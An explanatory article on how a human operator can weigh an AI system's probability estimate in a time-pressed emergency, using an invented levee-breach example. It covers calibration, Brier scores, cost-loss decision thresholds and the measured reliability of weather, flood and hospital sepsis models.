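# Human oversight of AI in life-and-death emergencies: checking a machine's probability estimate when time is short

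## What does it mean when a machine gives a 49 percent chance of a breach?

Human oversight of AI in emergencies means keeping a person in charge of a decision that a machine informs, when lives depend on the outcome and time is short. Software estimates how likely a disaster is, and an operator can act on the estimate, overrule it or ask for more information. Doctors, weather forecasters, flood authorities and air-defence crews all work with such estimates, which very often come as a single probability.

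The example used from here on is invented. One night, a river is high against a levee, the earth embankment that keeps it out of a town. A monitoring system shows the duty operator a 49 percent chance that the levee will breach within six hours. Clearing the low-lying streets would take most of that time, so the operator has about ten minutes to decide whether to order the evacuation.

### 49 percent of what?

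A percentage is ambiguous if people aren't told what it is a percentage of. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, rain follows the next day in three cases out of ten. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose that reading, but the most common choice in the four European cities was that it would rain 30 percent of the time. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that the forecast lacks a reference class, the set of cases to which the percentage applies. They describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five patients in ten would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent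 of their own sexual encounters. A tired operator could misread the levee figure in the same way, taking 49 percent to mean the share of the embankment that will give way.

The 49 percent figure must refer to a defined event. Water running over the top of a levee, a hole in the levee, and water in the streets are three different events. The method in PreventionWeb's *A framework for modelling the probability of flooding under levee breaching* gives the probability of flooding once a breach has occurred, which an operator could easily mistake for the probability of the breach.

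A 49 percent estimate also needs a time window. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) says the simplest definition of risk is the probability that a system fails in a given time frame. If the danger to a levee stayed constant from hour to hour, a 49 percent chance of a breach over six hours would mean about 11 percent over the first hour and about 93 percent over a full day.

The requirement that is easiest to miss is an assumption about what people do in the meantime. Operators sometimes prevent a failure that a risk model predicts, and Paté-Cornell cites the pilot who landed an airliner safely on the Hudson River in 2009. At the levee, crews may be stacking sandbags, and an engineer upstream may be able to hold water back. If the system's designers built it on records of floods that crews fought, the 49 percent already reflects the effect of sandbagging. If the operator then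 pulls the crews out for their own safety, the true chance of a breach is higher than 49 percent.

### Why one night cannot settle it

A 49 percent chance of a breach leaves a 51 percent chance that the levee holds, so neither outcome should surprise anyone. According to the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a panel of forecast specialists under the World Meteorological Organization, a single probability forecast is difficult to verify, and verification takes a set of them. One outcome does carry some evidence. If a rival system had put the chance at 5 percent, a breach would be about ten times as probable on the first estimate as on the second, which is a reason to lean towards the first. But the breach would not prove the second estimate wrong, because a single outcome can disprove only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent.

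The levee either has a weak seam of sand in it or it does not, so it is unclear what the 49 percent describes. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers several interpretations of probability (a share of some group, a limit over endless repetitions, a person's degree of belief) and finds the idea of a risk for one individual case "subtle and elusive". His most workable version defines the probability relative to a stated body of information. One of his examples is President Obama's remark, days after the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, that it had been "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was either in the house or not, so the 55 percent described what Obama's advisers knew.

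A 49 percent chance of a breach does not mean "probably safe" either. Someone who rounds 49 percent down to "safe" would have to round 51 percent up to "doomed", though the risk is nearly the same. Civil courts use 50 percent as a cutoff, but evacuations have no such rule. The action threshold, the probability above which acting has the lower expected loss, depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

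The operator should first compare the figure with the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the whole class of cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through a study of 894 women with ovarian tumours, of which 434 were malignant, a base rate of 49 percent. A surgeon given an estimate of 49 percent for one of these women would learn nothing beyond the base rate. But if one high-water night in a thousand ends in a levee breach, an estimate of 49 percent means that the evidence has raised the chance almost five-hundredfold.

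### Ten forecasts worked by hand

A single forecast proves little, so statisticians judge a system over many forecasts. The two most important properties are calibration and discrimination. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that of all events given a 49 percent chance, about 49 in 100 occur. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, writes this condition as P(Y = 1 | s = r) = r for every score r, where s is the score and Y = 1 means that the event occurs. A system discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. A system can have either property without the other.

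The table shows invented forecasts for ten stretches of levee under high water, three of which breached. Real breaches are far rarer, but three in ten keeps the arithmetic simple. System A's forecast varies from stretch to stretch, while System B's is always the base rate, 30 percent.

| Stretch | Breach? | A's forecast | A's squared gap | B's forecast | B's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
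| 1 | no | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 2 | yes | 50% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.49 |
| 3 | no | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 4 | no | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 5 | no | 50% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 6 | yes | 50% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.49 |
| 7 | no | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 8 | yes | 50% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.49 |
| 9 | no | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 10 | no | 50% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Average | 3 in 10 | | **0.13** | | **0.21** |

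Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, taken over groups of similar forecasts and weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (forecasts in group ÷ all forecasts) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

System A gave 10 percent for five stretches and none of them breached, a gap of 10 points. It gave 50 percent for the other five and three of them (60 percent) breached, again a gap of 10 points. Its expected calibration error is therefore 0.10. System B gave 30 percent for all ten stretches and three breached, so its error is zero. That is a perfect score, but B is useless to an operator with one evacuation team to send, because its estimate is the same for every stretch.

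The problem shows up in discrimination, the ability to give higher forecasts to the stretches that breached than to those that held. Pairing each stretch that breached with each that held makes 21 pairs. The concordance statistic is the share of pairs in which the breached stretch had the higher forecast, with ties counted as half. For yes-or-no events, it equals the "area under the curve" that medical papers report. A score of 0.5 means no ability to discriminate, and 1 means a perfect ranking. System A gets 15 pairs right and ties on 6, so it scores 18 out of 21, or 0.86. System B ties on all of them and scores 0.5.

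The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and it reflects both properties. Lower scores are better, so A (0.13) does better than B (0.21). Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), with a similar demonstration. In his example, ten actual rain forecasts score 0.19, and a constant forecast of 30 percent, the true frequency of rain over those ten occasions, scores 0.42. He added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are double the modern ones. The constant forecast's modern score is 0.21, the same as system B's.

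Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Suppose that the true chance of a breach is 49 percent. A system that states 49 percent has an expected score of 0.49 × 0.51² + 0.51 × 0.49², or about 0.25. If it states 0 percent to sound reassuring, its expected score is 0.49, and if it states 100 percent, 0.51. Lower scores are better, so the system does best by stating the true chance. But 0.25 is also the worst expected score a truthful forecast can have, because a forecast near 50 percent gives little indication of whether the breach will happen. Brier remarked that the most useful forecasts are generally those near the extremes.

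He also checked calibration on a longer series of 85 forecasts. When the forecaster gave a 40 to 59 percent chance of rain, it rained 29 percent of the time. Someone who knew that record would have treated a forecast of about even odds as a chance of about three in ten.

Each of these measures can make a system look better than it is. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that a good Brier score is easy to get when events are rare. If one case in a thousand ends in a breach, a system that always states 0.1 percent scores about 0.001, which is nearly perfect, yet its estimates don't help anyone see which cases are more likely to end in a breach. Discrimination ignores the size of the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from their ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave the concordance statistic unchanged, even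 though a woman at extremely high risk would then appear to need no major surgery.

Good calibration holds for a group, not for each case in it. Suppose half of all the levees that ever received a 49 percent estimate were clay and half were sand, and that 20 in 100 of the clay levees breached and 78 in 100 of the sand ones did. The average is 49, so the system is calibrated, but the estimate is far too low for an operator who stands behind a sand levee. Hu argues, in writing about fairness in risk scores for people, that every case belongs to many groups at once and only a perfect predictor could be calibrated in all of them. The same applies to levees. Calibration still has value, but an operator who is told that a system is calibrated should ask which levees that holds for.

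### Where the number comes from

The same two digits can come out of very different machinery, and the operator needs to know which kind is running.

One kind is a statistical model trained on past cases, such as the ovarian cancer model ADNEX. Its developers fitted it to 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012, and a later study tested it on the 894 women mentioned above, where its concordance statistic was 0.91. A 49 percent estimate from such a model means roughly that 49 percent of recorded cases with similar features had the event. How reliable the estimate is depends on how many cases there were and how closely they resemble the present one. No levee authority has thousands of breaches to learn from, as hospitals do with tumours, and the breaches on record may come from other rivers and soils.

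When there are few or no past failures to learn from, engineers can use physics to calculate whether a structure will fail. *Slope Instability of the Earthen Levee in Boston, UK* (2014) describes *Virtual Dike*, a program that does this for a real embankment as part of a flood early warning system. It uses the finite element method, which divides the embankment into small pieces and calculates the forces on each. It can run on live readings from water-level sensors or on the high water forecast for a coming surge. Each run shows only whether the slope slides or holds. To get a probability, an engineer repeats the run many times with different plausible values for soil strength and water level, and counts how many runs end in a breach. If 49 out of 100 do, the estimate is 49 percent. In another 100 runs, chance alone could move that count by up to about ten either way. More runs reduce this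 variation, but they don't correct an error common to all of them, such as an animal burrow missing from the model.

Some people distrust any probability that isn't based on a record of failures. Paté-Cornell recalls that a reviewer rejected her analysis of the space shuttle's heat shield because it did not rest on "data", meaning missions that had already ended in disaster because of the tiles. There were no such missions yet, so his standard would have ruled out any estimate until 2003, when a piece of insulation struck the wing of *Columbia* and the crew died.

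A classifier's raw score may not be a probability. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as sensor patterns into "failing" and "sound". A neural network classifier produces an unbounded number for each category, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. These values look like probabilities, but *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed on several image and language tasks that they need not match how often the network is right.

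Engineers can correct a network's scores with temperature scaling, a simple method that divides all the logits by one constant chosen on data that the network has not trained on. With two categories and a constant of 2, a score of 88 percent becomes 73 percent. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this changes the network's confidence but not its choice of category. *MOMO* (2021), which describes a program for sorting medical scans, chose its constant to minimise expected calibration error, so that a prediction with a score of 0.8 should be right about 80 percent of the time on scans like those used to set the constant. But the method does little to correct a score like the levee operator's 49 percent. In a two-way classifier, dividing the logits by a number above 1 pulls every score towards 50 percent, so a raw 49 hardly moves, even if levees with that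 score breach only one time in ten.

Finally, the number may be a language model's stated confidence, which is a probability the model writes in its answer when asked for one. The model produces "49 percent" in the same way as the rest of its text, one fragment after another. It may first have run a hydraulic calculation or looked up the base rate, or it may have done neither, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. A stated confidence can still be well calibrated, but that has to be measured for each model and kind of question, as Brier did with his rain forecasts. A fluent explanation of the number is no substitute for that measurement.

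### Short time and unequal knowledge

An operator with a free week could deal with most of this by finding out how the figure was produced, pulling the record of past estimates and grouping them by soil type. The operator at the levee has ten minutes, and others have less. Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the National Operations Center at the United Arab Emirates' emergency authority, told a panel in May 2026 that response teams often had just 90 seconds to act during missile and drone threats, according to Khaleej Times' *People make the call* (2026). Establishing calibration takes a long series of forecasts with known outcomes, so it has to be done before the alarm. Paté-Cornell describes the smaller choice that remains during an emergency, which is whether to decide on what is known or spend some of the time on one more piece of information, if it is worth the delay.

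The other difficulty is that the machine and the operator each have relevant information that the other lacks. The monitoring system may process hundreds of pressure readings, more than any person could follow. The operator may have just had a call from a patrol that saw muddy water seeping from the foot of the embankment, or may remember that a contractor moved one of the gauges last week. On Dawid's account of probability, the machine's 49 percent and an operator's private 80 percent can both be reasonable, each relative to its own information. Using either estimate to correct the other requires knowing how the information behind them differs.

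The 49 percent may reflect a design choice that the operator cannot see. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research accepts that deliberately forecasting an event too often may be justified when missing one would do great harm. Paté-Cornell would keep such preferences out of the estimate and leave them to the person who decides, but she also warns that AI systems that recommend decisions can have a built-in attitude to risk that their users never see. The figure on the screen might be the system's actual estimate, or it might be an estimate of 30 percent that a cautious designer has raised to 49. If the designer has raised it, an operator who adds a safety margin is counting the same caution twice.

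## When does it matter whether the true figure is 49 percent or something else?

If a designer raises an estimate from 30 percent to 49, whether the operator should act differently depends on the decision. In some decisions the operator should act the same way at 5 percent as at 95 percent, while in others a shift of two points reverses the choice.

### Where the action threshold comes from

Suppose that acting costs C in expected losses whether or not the levee breaches, and that it prevents a loss of L if the breach comes. An expected loss is a loss multiplied by its chance, so a one in ten chance of 20 deaths counts as 2 expected deaths. If the operator acts, the expected loss is C. If the operator does nothing, it is p × L, where p is the probability of a breach. Acting is the better choice when

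p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the threshold for acting. Losses that happen whether or not anyone acts, such as the deaths of people who refuse to leave, appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

The rule comes from weather forecasting. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on the effectiveness of weather warnings. Someone with an icy road or an exposed crop can pay C to protect it, or risk losing L. According to Carter's *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972), Thompson and Brier's 1955 version of the rule says they should protect it if the probability is above C/L, shouldn't if it is below, and can do either if the two are equal. Real thresholds tend to be low. Richardson lists studies that put the ratio at 0.03 for drying raisins, between 0.01 and 0.12 for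 loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, which means a highway authority with that last ratio should send out its trucks at a 13 percent chance of ice.

Pauker and Kassirer brought the same reasoning into medicine in 1975. They considered a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient has the disease. They called the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease B, and the net harm of treating one who does not H. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their threshold as 1/(1 + B/H). This reduces to C/L, because H is the cost of acting, C, and B is the loss avoided minus that cost, L − C.

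Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, they can count that outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the loss. The same error can occur with levees. Suppose the levee system's 49 percent is the chance of deadly flooding in the streets, while the loss figure is an average over all breaches, including those that send water into empty fields. The operator would then discount for harmless breaches twice and underestimate the danger.

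Some evidence suggests that doctors change their decisions in this way. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave written cases to 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians. In the cases of suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, the probability of disease was always 50 percent, and only the benefits and harms of treatment varied. Fewer participants chose to treat as the threshold rose. The test was an easy one, because the instructions for the first case told participants the probability above which they should treat.

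### A town and a hospital

The operator at the levee has two decisions to make on the same 49 percent. All the loss figures here are invented.

The first decision is whether to evacuate the low-lying streets. Evacuating them at night causes 1 expected death, because drivers crash in the dark and frail people collapse. If the levee breaches, the evacuation prevents 40 deaths. The threshold for evacuating is therefore a breach probability of 1/40, or 2.5 percent.

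The levee also protects a hospital, and the operator must decide whether to have its intensive-care patients moved. Patients on ventilators can die in an ambulance, so the move is expected to cause 4 deaths. It would prevent 8 if the levee breaches, so the threshold for moving them is a breach probability of 4/8, or 50 percent.

The table gives the expected deaths for each choice, depending on the true chance of a breach. It leaves out the deaths that would happen either way.

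| True chance of a breach | Town: stay | Town: evacuate | Hospital: stay | Hospital: move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.08 | 4 |
| 4.9% | 1.96 | 1 | 0.39 | 4 |
| 30% | 12 | 1 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 49% | 19.6 | 1 | 3.92 | 4 |
| 80% | 32 | 1 | 6.4 | 4 |

For the town, evacuating is the right choice unless the true chance is below 2.5 percent, so it would still be right if the machine's estimate of 49 percent were ten times too high. It therefore doesn't matter whether a cautious designer raised the estimate from 30 percent to 49. If the true chance is below 2.5 percent, evacuating causes at most 1 more expected death than staying.

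The hospital case is harder. If the true chance is 49 percent, leaving the patients in place results in 3.92 expected deaths and moving them results in 4, so the choice hardly matters. But if the true chance is 80 percent, leaving them results in 6.4 expected deaths, so an operator who trusts the 49 percent estimate loses 2.4 more lives on average than one who moves them. If the true chance is 30 percent, trusting the estimate does no harm, because leaving the patients in place is still the right decision. If the screen showed 51 percent instead, the operator would move the patients, which would result in 1.6 extra expected deaths if the true chance were 30 percent. The operator should therefore worry that an estimate just below the threshold is too low and that one just above it is too high.

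A machine that gave only a yes-or-no forecast would serve one of these decisions badly. Carter assumes that forecasters who issue such forecasts predict whichever outcome is more likely, which amounts to assuming that every user has a threshold of 50 percent. On this night the forecast would be "no breach". That suits the hospital, but anyone who relied on it for the town would accept 19.6 expected deaths to avoid 1. Richardson found the same problem in real rain forecasts made five days ahead. A yes-or-no forecast from a single run of the weather model did not benefit users with thresholds below 20 percent or above 60 percent. Probabilities from many runs were worth more to every user, partly because each user could act at their own threshold and partly because many runs contain more information than one.

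### What certainty would be worth

Suppose someone could tell the operator for certain whether the levee will breach. The operator would then move the hospital's patients only if the answer was yes. There is a 49 percent chance of that answer, so the expected loss would be 0.49 × 4, or 1.96 deaths. Without the answer, the best available choice is to stay, at 3.92. The difference, 1.96 expected deaths, is the value of perfect information. In general,

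value of perfect information = min(C, p × L) − p × C

where "min" means the smaller of the two.

Knowing for certain whether the levee will breach would save almost two lives on average, even though the choice between staying and moving hardly matters at 49 percent, because both choices are about equally likely to turn out wrong. If the patients stay and the levee breaches, 8 die instead of the 4 who would have died in a move. If they move and the levee holds, 4 die who would have survived by staying. Either mistake leads to 4 avoidable deaths, and an operator who has only the 49 percent estimate will make one of them about half the time.

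Perfect information is most valuable at the threshold. Below it, the formula reduces to p × (L − C), which increases as the probability of a breach rises. Above it, the formula becomes C × (1 − p), which decreases as that probability rises. For the hospital, perfect information would reduce expected deaths by 2 at the threshold of 50 percent, but by only 0.4 at 10 or 90 percent.

The town has far more lives at stake, but certainty would prevent fewer expected deaths there. At 49 percent it would prevent 0.51, because the operator will evacuate anyway and certainty can only spare the town a needless evacuation. If the screen showed 2.5 percent, it would prevent almost twice as many.

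No real check can be worth more than perfect information, and real checks take time. Doctors face the same limit with medical tests. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, the 1980 paper that extended Pauker and Kassirer's rule, derived two thresholds in place of one. Without testing, the doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold and treat if it is above the upper one. A test is worth doing only between the two thresholds, where its result could change the decision.

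An operator who sees 49 percent should therefore first ask how far it is from the threshold for the decision at hand, to decide how to use the ten minutes. The operator can order the town's evacuation at once and should use any remaining time to check the figure for the hospital.

### Objections to deciding by expected loss

Nobody knows that an evacuation will kill one person and save forty. Doctors, engineers and relatives may dispute both numbers, and whether the death of a patient with days to live should count as much as a child's. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary on the 1975 paper, accept that people have difficulty valuing outcomes and that every method of doing so is open to criticism.

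Uncertainty about the losses is easier to handle than disagreement about them. If the evacuation might save 20 people in a breach or might save 60, and the two are equally likely, the operator can use the average of 40. When people disagree about the losses, Gouvernet and colleagues point out that the method can work without exact values, because a user can vary them and see whether the decision changes. At 49 percent, evacuating the town is right unless the evacuation would kill about 20 people or would save only 2. Few disputes about the town would be that wide. But a small change in the hospital's figures reverses the decision. If moving the patients would prevent 8.2 deaths instead of 8, the threshold drops below 49 percent. Spending the night refining the probability from 49 to 52 percent would make little sense when the loss figures might be wrong by a third.

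The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the losses from a threshold, which helps when people can't agree on the losses. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy at a 20 percent risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower risk. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives a ratio of 19 for a threshold of 5 percent. An operator who refuses to evacuate the town at 49 percent implies that leaving people in the path of a flood is hardly worse than evacuating them for nothing. Most people would probably drop that position once they heard it put that way. Richardson describes a related method, in which the user chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble on the best or the worst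 one. A hospital's managers could state their threshold as the probability at which they have no preference between moving the patients and taking the risk, without putting a price on anyone's life.

Some people object that expected loss treats all deaths alike, when a death the operator causes may be worse than one the operator fails to prevent. A patient who dies in the ambulance would be alive if nobody had given the order. This distinction seems to influence doctors. In the 2014 experiment, a model that added intuition and regret, both over harming a patient and over failing to help one, matched the participants' choices better than expected loss did. This result doesn't establish whether doctors should choose this way.

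The rule can account for this distinction. In their 2018 paper, Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a weight for the patient's preferences, and the same weight can also represent a moral judgement. If a death caused by acting counts double, both thresholds double, to 5 percent for the town and 100 percent for the hospital. The operator should still evacuate the town, but the hospital's patients should stay unless a breach is certain. Any estimate short of certainty then leads to the same decision for the hospital, so debate about that decision should focus on the weight.

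One reason to keep that weight small is that the patients who might die in the ambulance are the same ones who might drown in their beds, and people usually condemn causing a death most strongly when one person is harmed to benefit others. A patient who wants to live has reason to care about the total chance of dying, whatever the cause. The argument is weaker in the town, where the frail run most of the risk of an evacuation and the people in the lowest streets gain most from it. But the town's decision would change only if a death caused by the evacuation counted almost 20 times as much as a death in the flood.

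A low threshold also means many false alarms, and people may stop listening. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each miss an hour's work lose about $60 between them, and a wolf could take three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore raise the alarm at a 10 percent chance of a wolf, even if nine alarms in ten prove false. In the fable, the villagers lose patience after far fewer than nine false alarms.

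Roulston and Smith then add this loss of patience to the model. In their simplest version, the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which the authorities issue it, so if they warn at 60 percent, 60 percent of people respond. When protection is cheap, the best threshold for issuing a warning rises from nearly zero to about 58 percent. Britain's severe weather service was using a similar threshold, 60 percent, for its early warnings. A 58 percent threshold would rule out evacuating the town at 49 percent.

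This is the most serious objection, but it rests on an assumed link between false alarms and obedience, which Roulston and Smith call poorly understood. Patients on ventilators also don't decide whether to obey a warning. The 58 percent figure assumes that high and low forecasts are equally common. When Roulston and Smith modelled rare events and a public with little tolerance for false alarms, raising the threshold reduced average losses by less than 5 percent. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.5, like the hospital's, raising it made very little difference in any version of the model.

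The operator can also count lost trust as a harm of evacuating. At 49 percent, evacuating the town saves an average of 18.6 more lives than staying, and there is a 51 percent chance that the alarm is false. The damage to trust would outweigh the benefit only if a single false alarm led to more than about 36 deaths in later floods. For that to happen, nine in ten of the 40 people an evacuation saves in a breach would have to ignore the next real warning. One false alarm is unlikely to cause that, although a long run of them might.

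The last objection concerns harm that nobody can undo. Thompson and Brier meant their rule for decisions that people make repeatedly, so that good and bad nights average out. A town that loses a whole street cannot recover it on later nights. Paté-Cornell points out more generally that an expected value is not enough for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives more weight to the extremes. Carter describes a strategy of protecting more often than the rule recommends, for businesses that could not survive a run of losses. He tested it on five-hour forecasts of cloud height at Seattle, using a scale of costs drawn up for aircraft landing and taking off. The cautious strategy cost 11.2 percent of the losses that protection could have prevented, slightly more than the 10.3 percent for the ordinary rule.

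Giving extra weight to irreversible harm does not always favour doing less, because acting and waiting can both be irreversible. The operator can't bring back a patient who dies in an ambulance or reopen a flooded road to the hospital. If there will still be time to move the patients in an hour, staying for now keeps both options open, which counts somewhat in its favour. If the road is about to flood, staying is as final as moving. For the town, giving extra weight to the worst outcome only strengthens the case for leaving. For the hospital, it favours moving, since staying could mean either no deaths or about eight. If the operator counts the deaths in a breach as 10 percent worse because they happen all at once, the threshold for moving falls to about 45 percent. Counting deaths caused by acting as worse raises the threshold. The two choices differ by only 0.08 expected deaths, so either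 judgement is enough to decide between them, and the operator could defend both judgements.

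## How reliable are the probabilities of forecasting and risk models used in emergencies?

Comparing an estimate with a threshold only helps if the estimate is roughly right. Forecasters improve by finding out where they went wrong, so probabilities should be better in fields with more outcomes to learn from. Rain forecasters learn the outcome every day, while levee engineers may wait decades. Hospital staff learn it within days, although doctors can disagree about what it was.

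### Rain, storms and rivers

In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim checked almost 13 million American rain forecasts against what fell at 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. The National Weather Service did well, though its forecasts tended to be too low. In the warm half of the year, its next-day forecasts averaged 19 percent, and rain fell 22 percent of the time. Its forecasts for three days ahead averaged only 16 percent, though rain was just as frequent. Most of the service's stated probabilities failed the calibration test, but with so many forecasts even a small error can fail. With 20,000 forecasts of 50 percent, the test would fail a forecaster who was off by one percentage point.

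The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were worse than stating the average frequency of rain every time. In the warm season, they also strayed further from that average than its next-day forecasts did. Bickel and colleagues attribute this to the company's procedure, in which human forecasters adjusted the first six days and left the later ones to the computer. Bickel and Kim had earlier found that the company artificially avoided forecasts of 50 percent, so a customer who saw 40 or 60 percent couldn't tell whether the forecaster had meant 50.

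Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) use their own judgement to estimate the probability that each area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. According to NHC's *Verification 2025*, they made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic that season. The 48-hour forecasts were generally well calibrated, although storms formed slightly more often than predicted when the stated probability was 70 to 90 percent. The seven-day forecasts were too low when the stated probability was 10 to 30 percent. This suggests that people can learn calibration as well as programs can if they get regular feedback.

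River forecasts from newer AI models look less dependable. *HydroDiffusion* (2025) tested one on 531 watersheds and looked at high flows, meaning the top 10 percent. The model's probabilities were more useful than the base rate up to about 60 percent, but unreliable above that. Most of its forecasts were close to zero, so the high ones, which matter most in an emergency, could be checked against the fewest outcomes. Flows in the top 10 percent are also much more common than floods that threaten a levee.

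*Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2026) reports on a model that understated the uncertainty in its forecasts. The model makes many forecasts of the same flood, and their spread should match the typical error of their average. In three versions of the model, the spread was only 0.35, 0.45 and 0.73 times that error.

Suppose a forecast puts the river's peak 20 centimetres below the top of the levee, and such forecasts are typically wrong by 20 centimetres. If the errors follow a bell curve, the water has about a 16 percent chance of going over. A set of forecasts with only 0.35 of the proper spread would put that chance at 0.2 percent. An operator who believed that figure would not evacuate the town, since it is far below the 2.5 percent threshold for doing so. This kind of overconfidence has little effect on a probability near 50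 percent, because the forecast peak is then close to the top of the levee and about half the forecasts are above the top whatever their spread.

### Sepsis scores in hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

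The best-known test of Epic's sepsis model came out in 2021. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes how researchers analysed close to 40,000 hospitalisations, excluding scores that came after a doctor had intervened. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 percent of those patients went on to have sepsis. Part of the problem was that Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis at the time clinicians recognised it and had included antibiotics among the predictors, so a doctor's own suspicion could raise the score.

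Later tests of this first version gave widely varying results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites areas under the curve from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that discrimination for five Epic tools, including the Deterioration Index, which warns that a patient is getting worse, was lower and more variable in outside tests than in Epic's own figures. According to Vaidya, Epic replied that most of those tests concerned first-generation models and that its current sepsis model had since undergone independent validation.

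That validation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version of the model performed better than the first at every site. For each health system, the table shows the score at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases and how many of the patients who reached that score had sepsis.

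| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Area under the curve | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A patient with a score of 30 is well above the alert threshold in Michigan and below it at Emory, even though each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients. Every flagged patient at Emory had a score of at least 37, but only a quarter of them had sepsis, so the score is not a percentage chance of sepsis. The time window also matters, since only 5 percent of all scores above the threshold at Emory came within 12 hours of the onset of sepsis.

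Even these results may make the model look better than it is, because Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a test for infection, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. They think the effect was small, because the sepsis rate did not change when the new version was introduced and the hospitals had already been using the old one for alerts.

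A larger gap in the evidence is that researchers mostly measure discrimination rather than calibration. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reviewed 75 studies of AI models for sepsis in intensive care. An area under the curve, which measures discrimination, could be extracted from 64 of them. Only 27 reported a test on outside data, and only three had prospective evidence, gathered as events unfolded.

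### How many outcomes it takes to check a figure

Suppose a system has given an estimate near 49 percent many times, and someone wants to know how often the event really followed. The number of cases needed is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the probability, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the constant for 95 percent confidence. With p at 0.49, it takes about 96 cases to pin the true rate within 10 points either way, and about 384 to pin it within 5. Halving the margin quadruples the cases. To get within a single point, which is the gap between the levee system's estimate and the threshold for moving the hospital's patients, would take about 9,600.

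The formula assumes the cases are independent. Bickel and colleagues make the same assumption for rain, but admit that it is false and that the true margins are wider. The hurricane centre issues forecasts every six hours, so many of the 664 forecasts concern the same disturbance. A levee system that updates its estimate hourly through a two-day flood produces 48 estimates of a single outcome.

Suppose a levee authority gets an estimated breach probability near 49 percent on one night a year. It would need 96 years to collect 96 cases, and if the system is calibrated, about 47 of those nights would end in a breach. Any town would rebuild its levee long before the 96 years were up. If 48 authorities pooled their records, they could collect the cases in two years, but the result would be an average over 48 levees on different rivers and soils.

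A short record can still expose a gross error. If a system gives a 49 percent chance of a breach on each of ten nights, and that figure is correct, the levee would hold every time only about once in 840 tries. A short record could even be enough for the town, whose threshold is 2.5 percent. Three breaches in ten nights would be very strong evidence that the true rate is above that threshold, because a 2.5 percent rate would produce three or more only about once in 600 tries. Ten nights would be useless for the hospital, because its threshold is so close to the estimate.

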